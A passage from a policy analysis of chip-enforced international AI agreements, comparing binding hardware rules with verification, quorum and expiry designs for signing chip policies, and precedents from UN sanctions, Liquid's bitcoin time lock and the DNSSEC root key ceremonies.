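| 1.2 | 93% | no limit | 17% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | 50% |
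| 3 | 37% | 48% | 67% |

At a 10% risk, cooperation fails once U(W), the value a state places on winning, exceeds about 2.2. This holds even if the other side notices the breach immediately and the race is even, so better verification cannot save the agreement.

A state that is already ahead may not want to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it under the example values. For it to join, its rival would have to offer concessions worth at least 8% of the status quo, or both would have to believe that the risk of catastrophe was above 17%.

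The least realistic assumption is that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit on P(W|D) in the example would fall from 74% to 61%. But a catastrophe could be much worse than losing, and if it were worth −1, the limit would rise again to 72%.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also allow for a catastrophe being worse than losing. In their model, both states prefer to pause if they consider the cost of losing control high enough, and that threshold is lower when the winner's advantage is smaller. They find that the temptation to race is greatest when the rivals are nearly level, because cutting corners could then decide the outcome, whereas in Aarne and Petrie's model a large lead makes cheating tempting. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors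 are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model of an AI race, the severity of a disaster has no effect on when a state deploys, because waiting does not stop its rival from causing the same disaster. But in a nuclear standoff, holding back preserves the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike is. Verification could make an AI race more like the standoff, because A's restraint does reduce the risk if B holds back only while it can see that A is doing the same.

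### One-sided failure and sudden collapse

Binding rules are most dangerous when they fail for only one side. Suppose A finds a software flaw that frees all its chips and keeps it secret. When B finds out months later, its own chips still enforce the limit, and if every approver must sign, A can block any update that would lift it. In the model, A might have a 55% chance of winning if B can respond to a breach at once, but 85% if the rules fail only for A. With the example values, cheating would be worth 0.74 to A in the first case and 1.15 in the second.

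A supermajority rule would weaken State A's position, because the other states could sign a policy that lifted the restrictions on their own chips. They would still have to agree on the policy and install it while A was using its lead.

Aarne and Petrie think A's advantage would grow more slowly if it had to tamper with each chip by hand. At one working day per chip, 50 technicians would need 200 days to free 10,000 chips, while a software flaw could free them all in a few hours. Tampering by hand would also give inspectors many chances to notice.

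Verification-only agreements can end for everybody at once. Each side keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips, which Aarne and Petrie call a "compute overhang", and could switch them overnight to prohibited work. Binding rules would slow this down, since a state that wanted to leave would have to build chips without the guarantee processor.

The danger of a collapse can also discourage cheating. If a collapse raised the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 30%, the limit on P(W|D) in the example would rise from 74% to 95%. This danger deters only deliberate cheating, however, and a false alarm could start the same race even if nobody had cheated.

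*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that chips should prevent violations, because a penalty is useless after a catastrophe. Nuclear inspectors can decide how often to visit by estimating a state's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI, since new capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Ammann helped produce the flexHEG reports, so she has a stake in the technology, but the argument does not depend on that.

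Aarne and Petrie agree that binding rules would be safer if a short breach could be decisive. But with nearly continuous verification, a cheating state might have only hours to gain a decisive advantage, and in April 2025 they did not consider it particularly plausible that a state could do so that quickly.

### How far rival states could trust the chips

Neither kind of agreement could safely rely on the security features of today's AI chips. Baker and colleagues found that these have a mixed record at best. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Chipmakers seldom ask leading outside experts to test their products, and they face pressure to put speed and early release ahead of security. Rival states also face the problem that one side may have designed or manufactured the chips. Some flaws cannot be repaired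 after production, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

For these reasons, Baker and colleagues recommend several independent ways of checking, including monitoring devices outside the chips, protection for whistleblowers and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. They conclude that most verification methods need years of research, but that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. States willing to admit foreign inspectors could therefore start a verification-based agreement before the chips were ready, but not a binding one, because an inspector cannot make a chip refuse a computation.

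The two kinds of agreement also need different levels of security. Ansari argues that chips for AI governance should be tamper-evident, meaning that inspectors can see when somebody has interfered with them, rather than completely tamper-proof. That standard suits verification well, because evidence of tampering lets the other states respond. Binding rules need stronger security, because B's chips would stay restricted even after B found the evidence.

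Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if 1,000 newly made devices were compromised, testing one in every thousand devices would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of them. By the same arithmetic, if A had tampered with 5,000 chips in data centres, random inspections at that rate would have an over 99% chance of catching at least one.

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, and many are unaccounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that as violations require less computation, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. It cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which located the data centres of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI covered only large, visible sites, and a government could find more. It traced 15.7 million chips to their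 owners, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites may miss facilities with less computing power than about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Hidden chips without a guarantee processor undermine both kinds of agreement, but they do more damage to a binding one. A could use them to break the rules without defeating any security feature, while B's registered chips went on enforcing those rules.

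### What to measure before choosing

The states could begin by measuring how long it takes to discover a breach and how long a bound state would then need to free its own chips. If discovery takes two weeks and freeing the chips takes another ten, a cheating state gets a two-week lead under verification and a twelve-week lead under binding rules. Joint exercises could measure both, with one team hiding a prohibited training run and another looking for it.

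Independent security teams should also test how many chips a single flaw can free from the rules. If every attack they found took days of work on each chip, a one-sided failure would be slow and visible, and binding rules would look much safer. If they kept finding flaws that worked on thousands of chips at once, the states should prefer verification. Failing to find such flaws would be weaker evidence, because a government could know of one and keep it secret.

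If the chips that inspectors cannot locate are numerous enough to carry out a prohibited training run, the states would have to find them before either kind of agreement could work.

The hardest quantity to measure is how soon unrestricted chips could do serious harm after an agreement collapsed. If a dangerous training run took months, the states would have time to detect it and respond, which favours verification. If existing models running on those chips could cause a catastrophe within hours, they could not respond in time, and the risk of a one-sided failure might be worth accepting.

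## What happens when a party refuses to sign

A chip cannot distinguish a state's refusal to sign a new policy from a missed deadline or a lost key. In each case it receives no valid policy and does what its designers programmed it to do when none arrives. Depending on the design, a refusal can therefore be harmless or stop a country's AI industry.

Suppose A, B and C are approvers, so every new policy needs all three signatures, and C refuses to sign the next one. Designers have four main options for what the chips do then.

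| What the chips do without a new policy | Effect of C's refusal | Who gains from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old policy indefinitely | The new rule fails | A state that the old rule suits |
| Lock down when the old policy expires | Every chip stops | A state that needs its chips less than the others do, or can bypass the lock |
| Fall back to a baseline ruleset | Frontier research stops, but approved everyday uses continue | A state that does little frontier research |
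| Keep the old policy if A and B sign an extension | The new rule fails, but the chips keep running | A state that the old rule suits, if the others would rather extend it than lose their chips |

### Who can afford to refuse

If the old policy never expires, a party can protect a loophole by refusing to sign the rule that would close it. But the chips keep running under the old policy, so the party cannot use its signature to demand concessions on anything except the new rule.

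A lockdown gives C much more leverage. Suppose AI chips are worth $10 billion a month to A and $2 billion a month to C. If C refuses to sign, A loses five times as much as C and may offer C trade or technology to end the dispute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that approvers could extract excessive concessions this way. C loses nothing by refusing if it has secretly found a way to bypass the lock on its own chips.

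A baseline ruleset costs every state less than a lockdown, but it can make refusing to sign easier for a state that is behind, because that state's losses may shrink the most in proportion. Suppose a fifth of A's chips do frontier research, compared with a twentieth of C's. If only that research stops, A loses $2 billion a month and C loses $0.1 billion. A's loss is now twenty times C's, so C could keep refusing for a long time.

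With extensions, A and B can keep the chips running without C. If C blocks a security fix, they can also decline to extend the flawed policy, which would stop C's chips along with their own. A permanent policy would not give them this option. A and B would lose a lot by carrying out this threat, but C could not ignore it.

### Enforcing an expiry date

The guarantee processor has to measure time in a building where its owner controls the power and the network. Petrie and Aarne consider two ways to do this, a secure real-time clock and a counter of processor cycles.

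A real-time clock has to keep running while the machine is unplugged, so it needs its own power source inside the tamper-proof enclosure. If the clock stops, the chip should treat its policy as expired. Otherwise an owner could keep an old policy from expiring by draining the battery.

A cycle counter measures how much a chip has run, and the chip stops when it has used up its allowance. At a billion cycles per second, an allowance for 90 days of continuous use is about 7.8 × 10¹⁵ cycles. The counter needs no battery, but an owner can save cycles by leaving the chip switched off. If B installs the current policy on 10,000 chips in January and turns them off, it can turn them on after the states approve a stricter policy in April and run them for 90 days under the old rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this risk, but then somebody outside the chip has to check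 the reports.

The update lifetime also determines how long an owner can put off a new rule. An owner who installs a three-month policy on 31 March can keep using it until the end of June, even if a new one is signed on 1 April. Weekly policies would cut this delay to a week, but operators would have to bring 52 policies a year into an isolated data centre instead of four. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering them through a data diode, a connection that lets data in but not out.

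A short lifetime also leaves less time to settle a dispute. Under a weekly policy, a refusal on Monday could stop the chips by Sunday. The states could avoid this by signing each policy long before the previous one expires. Renewing a three-month policy after two months, for example, would leave them a month to negotiate. Petrie and colleagues recommend early renewal for a related arrangement, in which each state irrevocably binds its own chips to a rule for a fixed time. A state that did not renew on schedule would give the others some warning.

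Petrie and Aarne also describe a design in which the chip needs a regular licence that specifies the lowest policy version allowed. A chip running version 12 can keep working under a licence that allows version 12 or later. If the states find a flaw in version 12, the next licence can require version 13, and chips that haven't updated will stop. Under this design, the states would need to agree on a new policy only when they wanted to change something, but whoever could withhold the licence could still shut down the chips.

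### What a baseline ruleset would permit

Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights, because no later vote can take away the computations it allows. To apply the exemption for small clusters, a chip would have to check how many other chips it was connected to and how fast data could leave the group. Without the check on data speed, an owner could link many small clusters into a large one. Petrie and colleagues suggest a size limit close to what malicious groups could build from other chips anyway, since a lower limit would achieve little.

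The baseline's list of approved workloads could include common scientific simulations as well as AI models. If the authorities put most of the popular models on the list, a refusal to sign would affect only developers.

These permissions would be risky because they are permanent. The authorities could not withdraw one even if they discovered years later that the approved model could help someone make a weapon. If a single state could approve programs, it could exempt its own research. Requiring every approver's signature would prevent this, but would also let C keep A's new models off the approved list.

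Mistakes in the baseline itself would be just as hard to correct, because nobody could force owners to install a better version. Petrie and Aarne also consider a baseline that slows the chip down instead of restricting what it can run. They point out that in either case, a generous baseline would leave the states little power to set rules, while a very strict one would be almost the same as a lockdown.

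### Extensions with three approvers

Suppose any one of A, B and C can extend the policy alone. No state can then stop the others' chips by refusing to sign, because a single willing state can keep every chip running. But a state can also cheat without help. For example, suppose all three sign version 13 in March, lowering the cap on training runs from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP because of new evidence of danger. B then secretly signs an extension of version 12 and installs it in one of its data centres. The chips there keep the higher cap, and they have no way to detect that version 13 exists.

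If two of the three states must sign an extension, B can cheat only by persuading A or C to cheat with it. However, any two states can then coerce the third by threatening not to sign, since its chips would stop running if both refused.

A and B's own chips would normally lock on the same day as C's, so carrying out the threat would harm them too. They could avoid this by secretly signing an extension, installing it in their own data centres and not giving C a copy. Requiring every extension to apply to all chips would not prevent this, because C's chips would accept the extension if C had it, and the chips cannot check who has received it.

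Requiring all three signatures would make secret extensions hardest, but any one state could then shut down the chips.

### The overlap between the two quorums

The same trade-off appears with more signers. Suppose n states can sign, a new policy needs u signatures, and an extension needs e, which is no larger than u. The chips then stop if n − e + 1 states refuse to sign an extension.

If a new policy needs signatures from u of the n states, and an extension of the old policy needs signatures from e of them, at least u + e − n states must sign both for both to take effect.

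| Signers | Signatures for a new policy | Signatures for an extension | States that must sign both | Refusals that stop the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to u + 1. If the states require one more signature for an extension, one more state has to double-sign, but it takes one fewer refusal to stop the chips. The states can improve both numbers only by requiring more signatures for new policies, which makes new policies harder to pass.

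In the row with a zero, an extension needs only two signatures, so if five of seven states approve a stricter policy, the two that voted against it can extend the old one for themselves. They would not be double-signing, because they never signed the new policy. To prevent this, e must be greater than n − u, so here an extension must need at least three signatures.

With seven signers, requiring four signatures for an extension seems a reasonable compromise. One dishonest state could not extend the old policy by itself, and if three states refused to sign, the other four could still keep the chips running. States with good ways of detecting secret extensions could require only three signatures.

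### Catching a state that signs twice

Aarne and Petrie suggest that each approver keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that adds a serial number or time stamp to everything it signs. Suppose B's device signs version 13 as number 41 and the secret extension of version 12 as number 42. When B signs version 14 in June, that signature is number 43, and the other states can see that 42 is missing.

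This would reveal the secret extension only after B had used it for three months. A stricter device could refuse to sign any extension of version 12 beyond 1 April once it had signed version 13 to start on that date. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

However, B would want a backup in case the device broke. If the backup held the same key, it could sign its own number 42 without leaving a gap in the first device's sequence. The hardware would also have to stop B from extracting its own key. That is harder to guarantee than protection against thieves, because B controls the building and can take as long as it likes.

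The states could also require every extension to appear in a public log before a chip accepts it. Web browsers use such logs to help catch authorities that issue false certificates for websites. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash is left. Changing any entry changes this final hash. In a log with 1,024 entries, an owner could prove to a chip that the log includes an extension by supplying ten other hashes, 320 bytes in total. C could also copy an extension from the log, so A and B could not keep one for themselves.

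However, an isolated chip cannot check whether its owner's log is the same as the public one, so several witnesses would have to sign the log's final hash. If the approvers were also the witnesses, the earlier trade-off would return, because a state could refuse to witness an extension, while a large enough group could sign a false log for its own data centres. Independent witnesses, such as universities in neutral countries, would make a false log harder to arrange, but they could also refuse to sign.

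Another remedy is to have chips prove which policy version they are running, with a safeguard against reverting to an older one. This works for chips that inspectors can reach, but not for chips that a state has falsely reported as lost.

The states could reduce the damage from double-signing by limiting how long anyone can extend a policy. If the limit were three months in total, B's secret data centre would eventually stop. But it would also apply to honest states that needed extensions during a long dispute.

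### Russia's veto of the North Korea panel

The UN Security Council has faced a similar problem with its sanctions on North Korea. For 14 years, it unanimously renewed the mandate of a Panel of Experts that investigated breaches. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the next renewal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained.

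The panel stopped work on 30 April (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024, *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*), but the sanctions remained in place (Lederer, 2024, Associated Press report on the vote). The panel's mandate expired unless the Council renewed it, while the sanctions had no end date, so a single veto could end the monitoring but not the restrictions.

Russia's representative objected to this difference, saying that only North Korea faced open-ended sanctions. Russia had proposed a one-year limit on the whole sanctions regime, tied to the renewal of the panel. If the Council had agreed, Russia could have ended the sanctions a year later by vetoing their renewal.

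The American representative said Russia refused to renew the panel because it had begun to report on Russia's own violations. Arms Control Today's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* describes a joint statement in which five states made the same accusation. Russia replied that the panel published biased information and served Western interests. Both explanations suggest that expiry is most useful to a party that the inspectors are investigating.

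Malta's representative said that most Council members had supported a technical rollover, meaning a renewal without substantial changes. The equivalent on a chip would be an extension. The 13 votes out of 15 would have been enough if a rollover had required only a majority, but Russia could veto a rollover just as it could veto a new mandate.

When the panel's mandate ended, countries that were breaking the sanctions had less to fear. The main difference with AI chips is that a chip locks when its policy expires, which hurts a cheating state too unless it has other chips or a way round the lock. The veto is a closer match for a verification-based agreement. If the inspectors' mandate needed unanimous renewal, a state could end inspections just as the inspectors came close to finding something.

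### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, negotiators tried to solve the veto problem by reversing the default. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted earlier UN sanctions but included a procedure called snapback. If a party to the deal reported a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, and Russia could not use its veto to stop them from returning.

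France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure on 28 August 2025, with the option due to expire on 18 October. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time.

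Iran, Russia and China rejected this outcome, arguing that the European states had no right to start the procedure. In October they declared that Resolution 2231 had ended. The reversed default had removed Russia's power to block the sanctions, but the sanctions still depended on each government to enforce them.

A comparable chip would return to stricter rules if any one approver complained, unless the others gathered enough signatures to prevent it. It would then apply those rules in both Moscow and Paris, even if the Russian government considered them unlawful. This is a large advantage if the complaint is justified, but it makes a false complaint more harmful because a state could not simply ignore it. A government that expected false complaints might insist on chips without this mechanism.

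A chip also could not settle disputes over who has the right to complain. In 2020, the United States tried to trigger the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Most Security Council members said it was no longer a party to the deal, and the Council took no action. A chip would have accepted the American signature as long as its list of authorized keys still included the American key.

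### The time lock on Liquid's bitcoin

The Liquid Network, a system for trading bitcoin, shows how power can pass to a smaller group when signers don't respond. Fifteen companies hold its signing keys, and moving the bitcoin takes eleven of them. *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue* (Back, 2020) describes a fallback that let any two of three emergency keys recover the funds if the network stopped for long enough. Blockstream, which developed Liquid and which Adam Back runs, held all three.

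A time lock kept the emergency keys from working while the network was active. The fifteen companies' systems were supposed to renew the lock with 14 days to spare. Signing required eleven companies, so any five could in principle have stopped it. If they had blocked signing for two weeks, the emergency keys would have given Blockstream control of the bitcoin.

In June 2020, a lock expired even though no one had refused to sign. The companies' signing devices and servers used different time settings, so the system sometimes renewed a lock just after it had expired. Back says the lock on 870 bitcoin lapsed for 40 minutes. James Prestwich, the developer who made the problem public, put it at about an hour, according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk. Back says Blockstream never accessed the emergency keys.

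Blockstream knew about the fault but had postponed the repair. Updating the signing devices required physical access, which the COVID-19 lockdowns made almost impossible. Meanwhile, the amount of bitcoin on the network grew from about 100 in December 2019 to more than 2,000. A temporary fix on the servers closed the gap but cut the safety margin to seven days. Designers of AI chips should therefore test whether signing devices, chips and servers use exactly the same expiry time, and should assume that some repairs will take longer than planned.

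By 2026 the lock had apparently been lengthened to 28 days, according to Sawinyh's *Liquid Network* (2026), written hours after an attacker withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin that September. The attacker had used a software flaw to create tokens with no bitcoin behind them, then exchanged them for real bitcoin. Blockstream's *Liquid Security Incident* (2026) says that nobody had compromised any keys. The signing devices approved the withdrawal because it passed all their checks, and Sawinyh points out that they approved two more batches after 95% of the reserve had gone.

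States that treat extensions as a formality could renew a policy with a serious flaw. They could reduce this risk by requiring a short security review before each extension.

Liquid stopped its network to repair the flaw and was producing blocks again by 9 September, three days after the theft. Its reserves were fully restored by early November, according to The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026). A shutdown for repairs uses up the same safety margin as a refusal to sign, so a treaty with short policy lifetimes might not leave enough time for a difficult repair.

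The comparison with chips has two main limits. Bitcoin measures a time lock by counting blocks in a public record that no single company can slow down, whereas each AI chip measures time inside its owner's building. Liquid's emergency keys also gave their holder control over the money itself. Extending a chip's policy is much less powerful because it only prolongs rules that the states have already accepted. A treaty that gave a smaller group emergency powers could limit them to such extensions, so that nobody could use a long silence to write new rules.

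## What the signing of the internet's root zone shows about shared custody

Under any of the signing rules, states have to keep their private keys both safe and usable for as long as the chips run. Since 2010, one public institution has let outsiders share control of the signing key that protects the internet's address book, and it publishes most of what it does.

### The key at the top of the address book

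When someone types a web address, a server called a resolver looks up the matching numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). An attacker who tampers with the answer can send the user to a fake site. The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add digital signatures to the answers so that resolvers can detect tampering.

The signatures form a chain. To check an answer from example.org, a resolver needs that domain's public key. A signature from .org confirms that key, and a signature from the root zone, the list of all top-level domains, confirms the key of .org. Nothing above the root zone can confirm its key, so each resolver stores the root's public key in advance, much as a chip would store its signers' keys. Engineers call such a stored key a trust anchor.

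A bad signature high up the chain affects everything below it. Cloudflare's *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (2026) describes how DENIC, which operates Germany's .de domain, started publishing incorrect signatures on 5 May 2026. Resolvers that check signatures have to reject answers with incorrect ones, so .de addresses suffered an outage. A bad signature on the root's own keys could do the same to every domain.

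Two organisations sign the root zone. Verisign, an American company, signs the zone's contents with a zone key that it changes every quarter. The root key, formally the key signing key (KSK), signs only the list of public keys that resolvers should accept for the root. The KSK belongs to ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, and is operated by its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI). PTI publishes its documents under the name IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority.

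### A root key ceremony

PTI normally uses the root key only four times a year, in a key ceremony in either El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia. The Culpeper site is a complete replica of the one in El Segundo, and each site stores the private key in hardware security modules (HSMs).

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven crypto officers to activate an HSM. PTI must choose them from separate organisations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* records number the officers separately for the eastern and western sites, so there are two groups of seven.

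Everybody in the room follows a script that PTI publishes along with a link to a live stream. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) assigns the roles, which include an administrator, controllers for the safes, and internal, external and staff witnesses. It also requires dual occupancy, so that nobody is alone in the secure area.

Each officer's smart card stays on site in a safe deposit box, and the officer takes home the key. On the day of a signing, the controllers open the safes and staff take an HSM out of its sealed, numbered bag. Three officers fetch their cards and insert them one at a time. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which PTI prints in its public policy, so the protection depends entirely on who has the cards.

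Staff then confirm that the new zone keys came from Verisign, either by tracing them back to the last approved set or by having Verisign representatives they recognise vouch for them. The HSM signs the list of keys while at least three officers remain in the room. Afterwards, staff shut the HSM down and seal it in a new bag.

PTI keeps encrypted backups of the root key at both sites. The key that decrypts them exists outside the HSMs only as seven shares, held by a separate group of seven people, and any five shares can rebuild it. The shareholders also come from outside the three organisations, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share. PTI would need them if, for example, it had to rebuild both HSMs at a site from the backups.

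The lower threshold for activation makes a failed ceremony much less likely. If each of the seven officers independently had a one in five chance of being unable to attend, a ceremony that needed three officers would fail about once in 200 times, and one that needed five would fail about once in seven. A threshold of three is reasonable here because three officers could do nothing without PTI's building, staff and HSMs.

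IANA (2026) reports that the root key operation has passed sixteen consecutive audits without exceptions. These audits test whether PTI followed its own controls, but a suspicious foreign government would also want to know whether those controls were good enough.

### One whole key in a box

The 3-of-7 rule controls access to an HSM. Once three cards have unlocked it, the HSM has the entire private key and produces an ordinary RSA signature. A resolver checks that signature against one public key, and this check does not show whether three officers were present. Someone who extracted the key from an HSM could forge signatures without any officers.

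The signing of the root zone differs from both designs that could let a chip enforce a quorum. With a signature list, the chip itself counts the approvals, and with a threshold signature, no single device ever holds the whole key.

The officers also have less power over PTI than the 3-of-7 rule suggests. When the pandemic stopped them from travelling in 2020, PTI considered drilling open three of their deposit boxes to get the cards, according to The Register (2020). Since PTI controls the building, the safes and the HSMs, and the PIN is public, its staff could probably unlock the key without the officers, though they would have to break boxes and seals. The officers would find out at the next ceremony, if not before. They are therefore better at detecting misuse than at preventing it, whereas a state in the approver system needs to do both.

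Both sites and all the backups are in the United States. An American court or security agency could in principle reach every copy of the key by pressuring one operator. When the system started, its link to the US government was explicit. *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues, 2010) describes a service that follows the requirements of the US Department of Commerce.

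The root still has a single operator, but the US government had also looked at a design closer to a treaty quorum. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from 2008, shows several root key operators who each hold a share of the key, and a minimum number of them must combine their shares to use it. The operators could have been in different countries, but they would have rebuilt the whole key each time they used it, a weakness that protocols such as FROST have since removed.

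### Signing a quarter ahead

Each ceremony prepares the signatures for the next calendar quarter. On 12 August 2026, for example, PTI signed the keys for October to December, seven weeks before the quarter began.

No signature on the list of keys may be valid for more than 21 days, so PTI makes a quarter's signatures all at once. It needs at least five, or more if they overlap, and Verisign publishes them in turn. Because each signature soon expires, an attacker cannot use an old list of keys for long. The policy also forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days in the future, which limits how far ahead PTI can normally sign.

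This margin was useful in February 2020. The day before a ceremony in El Segundo, routine maintenance revealed a fault that blocked access to one of the safes. Kim Davies, who runs PTI, postponed the ceremony and mentioned the Virginia site as an alternative (Davies 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). He briefed the officers, and a repair team started work on the Friday. *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies 2020) reports that the team opened the safe on Saturday and began fitting a new lock.

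The ceremony took place about three days late, but it produced signatures for the quarter that began on 1 April, more than six weeks later. If PTI had scheduled the ceremony only a day or two before that date, the broken lock could have disrupted the internet.

Two months later, the pandemic caused a bigger problem because the officers could not travel. Without another ceremony, resolvers that check signatures would have started failing in July, according to Domain Incite (2020). PTI moved the April ceremony from Virginia to California, near its staff, and kept attendance to a minimum. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four officers sent their deposit box keys to employees who stood in for them.

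The employees signed for three quarters instead of one, which covered the root until the end of March 2021. The last of these signatures would expire almost a year after the ceremony, far beyond the 180-day limit. PTI had added an exception to its policy on 7 April, sixteen days before the ceremony. PTI can now sign further ahead if it has reason to doubt that it can hold the next ceremonies on time, but it must keep the extra signatures to itself until they come within the normal limit. Verisign must agree to the early signing, and senior managers at both organisations must approve it.

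PTI did the same in February 2021, when it signed for the rest of the year, and held its next ceremony that October. It held only two ceremonies in the eighteen months from the start of April 2020, instead of the usual six.

This was sensible for an organisation that everyone involved wanted to succeed, but it temporarily gave PTI's employees both the HSMs and the means to unlock them. Rival states would see the same emergency measure as a takeover, so they would have to agree beforehand on who could stand in for an absent officer. Each would probably accept only its own citizens.

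### How resolvers learn a new root key

PTI also has to replace the root key from time to time, a process called a rollover. The longer a key is in use, the more time an attacker has to break or steal it, and regular changes give operators practice. Since no higher authority can vouch for the new key, PTI has to sign it with the old one.

Resolvers can do this automatically under a standard called RFC 5011. When a resolver finds a new key in a list signed by the current key, it starts a timer. It accepts the new key only if the key is still in a validly signed list after 30 days, or after the first list's cache lifetime if that is longer. If a thief used the stolen root key to introduce their own key, PTI would have that time to notice and respond.

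PTI withdraws an old key by publishing it with a marker called the revoke bit. A resolver that follows the standard stops trusting the key as soon as it receives this marked copy.

The first rollover showed how hard it is to tell whether everyone is ready. PTI generated the successor, KSK-2017, in October 2016 and planned to start using it a year later. Shortly before the planned date, ICANN postponed the change by at least one quarter because some network operators had not installed the new key, as SecurityWeek's *DNSSEC Key Rollover Delayed to Prevent Users Going Offline* reported.

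The delay lasted a year. Wessels of Verisign and Arends of ICANN (2026) explain that the warning came from a new feature that lets resolvers report which root keys they trust. The reports were confusing because some resolvers listed keys that had never belonged to the root, while others seemed to have the new key in one report and only the old one in the next. One explanation for the second group is that several resolvers were sharing an internet address. ICANN and Verisign used the extra year to contact software developers and operators who had not added the new key.

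PTI switched to KSK-2017 on 11 October 2018. Wessels and Arends describe a few disruptions that better preparation could have prevented, and slides from ESNOG, a Spanish network operators' group, mention a mid-sized internet provider in Ireland among the visible cases. Some failures appeared late because resolvers cache old answers. Huston's *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (2018) describes the old signature gradually disappearing from those caches over the 48 hours after the change.

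PTI revoked the first key in January 2019, but Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of the resolvers that report their keys still had it in 2026. This is not very dangerous because PTI deleted the private key at both sites in 2019, in ceremonies that outsiders could watch.

### The abandoned key and the 2026 rollover

ICANN had planned to replace the root key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted the schedule. PTI generated a new key in April 2023 and copied it to the second site that July. It never used that key, because the manufacturer was ending support for the HSMs, which would have become outdated before the key did. PTI bought HSMs from a different vendor and generated another key, KSK-2024, in April 2024.

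The new key entered the root zone on 11 January 2025, so resolvers that followed RFC 5011 should have trusted it from 10 February. PTI then waited another twenty months before signing with it, partly to give time to operators who update their systems by hand.

Two ways of measuring readiness gave very different results. Wessels and Arends found that over 95% of the resolvers reporting their keys had adopted KSK-2024 after about 500 days. *Rolling the root key* (2026), from APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, measured users instead of resolvers. It used online adverts to make people's browsers look up special test names, which a resolver should answer differently depending on the keys it trusts. In April 2026, among users whose resolvers check signatures, under 20% had resolvers that appeared to trust the new key.

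APNIC calls the low figure improbable and attributes much of it to the method. The test relies on an error message that often prompts a user's device to try another resolver, and many resolvers do not support the test. The 95% figure leaves out resolvers that do not report their keys and counts a resolver with millions of users the same as one on a single laptop. As a result, nobody could say before the rollover how many people it would cut off.

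PTI began signing with KSK-2024 on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, Japan's domain registry.

*Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an independent check in the German newsletter Domain Brief, found no publicly known large outages in the first two days of the root zone's key change, but it found isolated problems. One administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, so emails were stuck. An ASUS router owner said the firmware contained only the old key. Forum posts like these probably miss many failures, particularly if people turned off signature checking, but a failure on the scale of the .de outage would have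 been hard to overlook.

The old key still works as a trust anchor. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists 11 January 2027 for its revocation and 22 March 2027 for its removal from the root zone. PTI plans to delete the private key in late April and generate the next root key the following day. If it keeps to these dates, replacing one key will take three years, from the creation of its successor to the deletion of the old private key.

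### Changing the algorithm

The next rollover will be harder because ICANN also wants to move from RSA to ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme with shorter signatures. Under ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), the work begins in the second quarter of 2027, and the RSA and ECDSA root keys then appear together for about two years. Domain Brief expects use of the RSA key to end in 2029.

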